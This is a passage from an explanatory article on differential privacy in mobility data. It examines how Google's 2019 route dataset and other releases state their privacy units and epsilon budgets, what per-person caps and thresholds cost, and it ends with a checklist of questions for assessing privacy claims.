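δ = (T/2) · e^(−(τ − 1)ε/T),

where τ is the threshold. With a cap of 10 and Google's threshold of 100, this is 0.7%, far too high for a table covering millions of people. A threshold of about 200 brings it down to 10⁻⁵, but every route with a published count between 100 and 200 then disappears.

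Google could avoid the need for δ by adding noise to every possible pair of areas, including the empty ones. New York's 6,213 areas form about 38.6 million pairs. If nearly all were empty, noise of scale 15 would push some 26,000 of them above a threshold of 100, and the table would show them as routes even though nobody used them. A threshold of 200 would reduce that number to about 36, so the higher threshold is useful whether or not Google adds noise to the empty pairs.

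Finally, the weekly privacy losses add up, so an ε of 0.66 a week comes to 34.3 over a year. To keep the whole year to 0.66 with the same weekly cap on each person's routes, Google would need noise with a standard deviation of about 1,100. It could instead publish one table for the year and cap each person's routes once. With a cap of 50 routes per person, the standard deviation would be 107, and the yearly counts would be larger than the weekly ones.

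The repair, a cap of 10 with noise scaled to match, cuts the accuracy of an attacker with perfect knowledge from about 83% to about 54% when the target has ten trips on published routes. Over 52 weeks, accuracy rises back to about 77% if the target contributes ten trips every week and the attacker knows which trips the software kept.

### What the cap costs

The cap removes more trips from frequent travellers. Someone with 32 different trips has only a 31% chance of keeping any particular one, including the trip to work, while someone with eight keeps them all. The table therefore undercounts the routes that frequent travellers use. Averaging over many weeks reduces the noise but not this bias.

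A low cap means more bias and a high cap means more noise. Kapp and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Standardized Mobility Reports with User-Level Privacy*, measured both effects on three datasets, with all of one person's trips in the dataset as the unit:

- GPS records of 182 people, mostly in Beijing, one of whom made 2,153 trips
- a survey of 75,208 residents of the Madrid region, with at most 20 trips each
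- a simulation of 378,759 people in Berlin, with at most 16 trips each.

One of their measures is how far the average visit would have to move to turn the altered map into the true one. At ε = 1, with the cap set at the largest number of trips anyone made, the distance was 17 km in Beijing, 202 metres in Madrid and 10 metres in Berlin. With trip-level protection, the distances were 354, 19 and 1 metres. The distance in Beijing is so large because the noise for everybody is scaled to the number of trips made by a single heavy user.

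Capping alone distorted the map of visits surprisingly little. With one trip per person and no noise, the distance was about 200 metres in Madrid and 60 metres in Berlin. People mostly return to a few places, so a small sample of their trips shows the general pattern. Capping distorted total trip numbers much more, because a cap of one discards at least two-thirds of all trips.

Kapp and colleagues found that a cap at the 90th percentile of trips per person reduced the error most in the majority of their tests. But a percentile computed from the protected data can leak information, so the publisher should take it from other data or compute it with differential privacy. Any cap per person also requires a user identifier on every record, which conflicts with the usual advice to collect as little personal data as possible.

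Their results for origin-destination matrices, the kind of table Google made, are discouraging. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 is worst, the error at ε = 1 and the highest cap was 1.44 in Berlin and 1.96 in Madrid. The error remained high with lower caps, and even in Berlin it fell below 1 only at ε = 10 or more.

Noise should distort Google's table less than this. The Berlin data average fewer than ten trips per pair of areas and the Madrid data about one trip for every seven pairs, while Google published only counts of 100 or more. The error measure also penalizes sparse tables heavily, because an empty pair gets the maximum error of 2 if noise makes its count positive. A high threshold would remove most of those pairs.

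In *Privacy Guarantees for Personal Mobility Data in Humanitarian Response*, Kohli, Aiken and Blumenstock tested larger populations and a practical use. They took phone records from the week after the 2015 battle of Kunduz in Afghanistan and the 2008 Lake Kivu earthquake in Rwanda, and built daily tables of movement between regions. They compared the differentially private total of trips out of the affected area with the true total, at ε of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. They set counts below 15 to zero.

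What they call individual-level protection caps each person's trips per day, so the unit is one person's day, and a week of tables uses seven times the stated ε. They set the caps at the 99th, 95th and 90th percentiles of daily trips. At ε = 0.5 the errors in the total were:

| Event and size of region | Trip-level protection | Cap at 99th percentile | Cap at 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, provinces | 2.5% | 18.0% (6 trips a day) | 21.9% (3 trips) |
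| Kunduz, districts | 5.0% | 14.1% (10 trips) | 23.7% (4 trips) |
| Lake Kivu, districts | 8.3% | 4.9% (14 trips) | 11.5% (6 trips) |
| Lake Kivu, sectors | 7.4% | 9.0% (20 trips) | 11.6% (9 trips) |

In the Kunduz result for provinces, a cap that should affect only about one subscriber in a hundred lowered the total by about 16% compared with trip-level protection. An aid agency that relied on the lower figure would plan for too few people.

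In one Rwandan case the cap appears to have improved accuracy, probably because larger noise pushes more small counts over the threshold of 15, which offsets the trips lost to the cap. At ε = 0.1 and the highest cap, the total for Rwandan sectors was 12.8% too high. A nearly correct total is therefore weak evidence that the counts for individual routes are right.

The ranking of regions changed less. Agreement on the three regions with the most out-migration fell from 90% to 86% for Kunduz at ε = 0.5 and rose from 95% to 100% for Rwandan districts. A publisher whose users only need to know where most people went can set a lower cap than one whose users need the totals.

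The extra noise may also be less necessary for large tables. Kohli and colleagues ran a version of the 2017 membership attack on province-level tables drawn from about 7 million Afghan subscribers. The attack's AUC was only 0.62 to 0.64 without noise, and trip-level noise barely changed it. They did not test the attack on the tables with capped trips. On the much smaller tables of Guan and colleagues, user-day noise stopped an attack that otherwise worked very well.

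### How other mobility releases compare

In April 2020 Google published its Community Mobility Reports, which tracked how the pandemic changed people's movements. Several people who had worked on the 2019 method helped write the documentation, *Google COVID-19 Community Mobility Reports* (Aktay, Bavadekar and colleagues, 2020). This time the definition includes the privacy unit, since it describes neighbouring datasets as differing by "a single user's data in a single day".

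The reports count visitors to seven kinds of public place, such as parks and pharmacies, in each country, region and county. Each visit adds to a count at all three levels, with ε values of 0.11, 0.11 and 0.22, which total 0.44. Google counted each person in at most four combinations of place type and location per day at each level, so the total ε for these visits is at most 1.76 per day. Time at home and attendance at work add 0.44 each, bringing the daily total to 2.64.

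This cap reduced accuracy only slightly, because 99% of US users averaged three or fewer combinations a day at county level. One person can affect only a few counts of broad place types over large areas, but many counts of routes between cells of 1.3 km². Aktay and colleagues could also add noise to every count, including zeros, so their guarantee has δ = 0. They still withheld counts below 100.

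The table below uses simple addition to convert the guarantees of this release and three others to cover one person's week. The figures for Facebook's Movement Range Maps (another pandemic dataset) and Google's Environmental Insights Explorer (which reports city travel by mode of transport) come from Desfontaines's list.

| Release | Stated unit | Stated ε | ε for one person's week |
|---|---|---|---|
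| Google research dataset | One person, one route, one week | 0.66 | Up to 46.2, assuming at most 70 trips |
| Community Mobility Reports | One person's day | 2.64 | 18.5 |
| Movement Range Maps | One person's day | 2 | 14 |
| Environmental Insights Explorer | One person's week | 2 | 2 |

The research dataset has the lowest stated ε and the highest converted one, 46.2. But that figure is for an extreme traveller, and Marta's five trips come to 3.3. Someone in the research dataset would need to make 28 different trips in a week to reach 18.5, the most that the Community Mobility Reports allow. The important difference is that the design of the reports limits everyone's loss, while the research dataset has no such limit.

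Some of these totals are incomplete. Aktay and colleagues spent additional privacy budget, typically about 10% of the normal amount, when they changed how they computed a measure. Facebook omitted regions with fewer than 300 users, and Desfontaines notes that this step does not appear to be differentially private.

A weekly total is also of little use for judging a release that continues for years. Each day of the Community Mobility Reports adds 2.64 to the permitted privacy loss (ε), so the total has no upper limit while publication continues. Kohli and colleagues put it at 805.2 after 305 days. The total became final only when Google stopped updating the reports in October 2022, by which time it was above 2,600.

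A publisher that wants to fix the total ε in advance has to set an end date or keep reducing the daily ε. If it halves ε every day, the total never exceeds twice the first day's value, but the noise doubles daily and soon makes the data useless. In practice, a publisher that keeps releasing data has to renew the guarantee, and the documentation should state how often.

### Stating the guarantee

*Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World* (Khavkin and Toch, 2025) splits the privacy unit into who it covers and for how long. The duration is easy to overlook. The paper classifies the word-prediction system in Google's Gboard keyboard as user-level, although its unit is one user's device for 24 hours. A claim of "user-level privacy" may therefore describe a guarantee that applies to each day separately.

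Comparisons between organisations have the same problem. Khavkin and Toch report a median ε of 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic research across the deployments and studies they reviewed. The commercial figures are mostly per day or another period, while many government figures cover a single release. A company that uses an ε of 2.7 a day exceeds a total of 5.8 on the third day, so the medians do not show that companies protect people better. Khavkin and Toch also found no stated reason for the choice of parameters in a quarter of the commercial deployments and 59% of the academic papers.

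Even specialists can misstate what ε means. The average Afghan subscriber in the 2020 data made 14 trips between provinces over 305 days, which gives a total ε of 7 at a trip-level ε of 0.5. Kohli and colleagues say this means an attacker can learn at most seven times more than without the person's data, but the definition allows a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. They also compare this average with the total ε for Google's reports, which is a maximum for every user.

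The US standards agency, NIST, published its final advice on such claims in March 2025. Near and colleagues say it is meant to help practitioners of all backgrounds think about differentially private software, and they list common "privacy hazards" in putting the mathematics into practice. According to a privacy company's summary, Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, the guidelines recommend user-level privacy as the safest default, with caps on contributions where needed. They do not specify how much accuracy to give up for it. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement that there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

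A public register of deployments would at least make these choices visible. OpenDP, an open-source software project, announced one built with its collaborators in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), and NIST has proposed hosting it. Slides by Howarth gave August 2026 as the approximate launch date for NIST's version. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* describes a format with fields for the privacy unit and the loss parameters, so a missing unit would be obvious. OpenDP warns that an entry is not an endorsement.

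Two sentences would have been enough to state the guarantee for the 2019 dataset. Differential privacy with ε = 0.66 and δ = 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹ protects whether a user made a given trip in a given week. A user who made k different trips in a week has a total ε of up to 0.66k for that week, k has no cap, and the data cover 52 weeks.

A reader who meets a new claim can check it with these questions:

1. Whose data does the guarantee cover, and for how long? If the claim gives only ε, assume that it may cover a single record.
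2. How many of these units can one person contribute? Look for a cap that the software enforces, since an estimate of normal behaviour doesn't limit anyone's loss.
3. What is the total for one person over the whole release? Start with simple addition, and if publication is open-ended, look for an end date.
4. Does the noise fit the claim? For Laplace noise, the scale multiplied by ε gives the largest change in the counts that the guarantee covers. For Google's dataset it is 1, which means one trip.
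5. What happens to small and empty counts? If the publisher drops them, check that δ allows for all the routes one person could reveal.
6. Which steps fall outside the guarantee? Common ones are thresholds applied to the true counts, later corrections and caps chosen from the data.
7. If one person's total ε is large, has anyone attacked the release itself and published the results?
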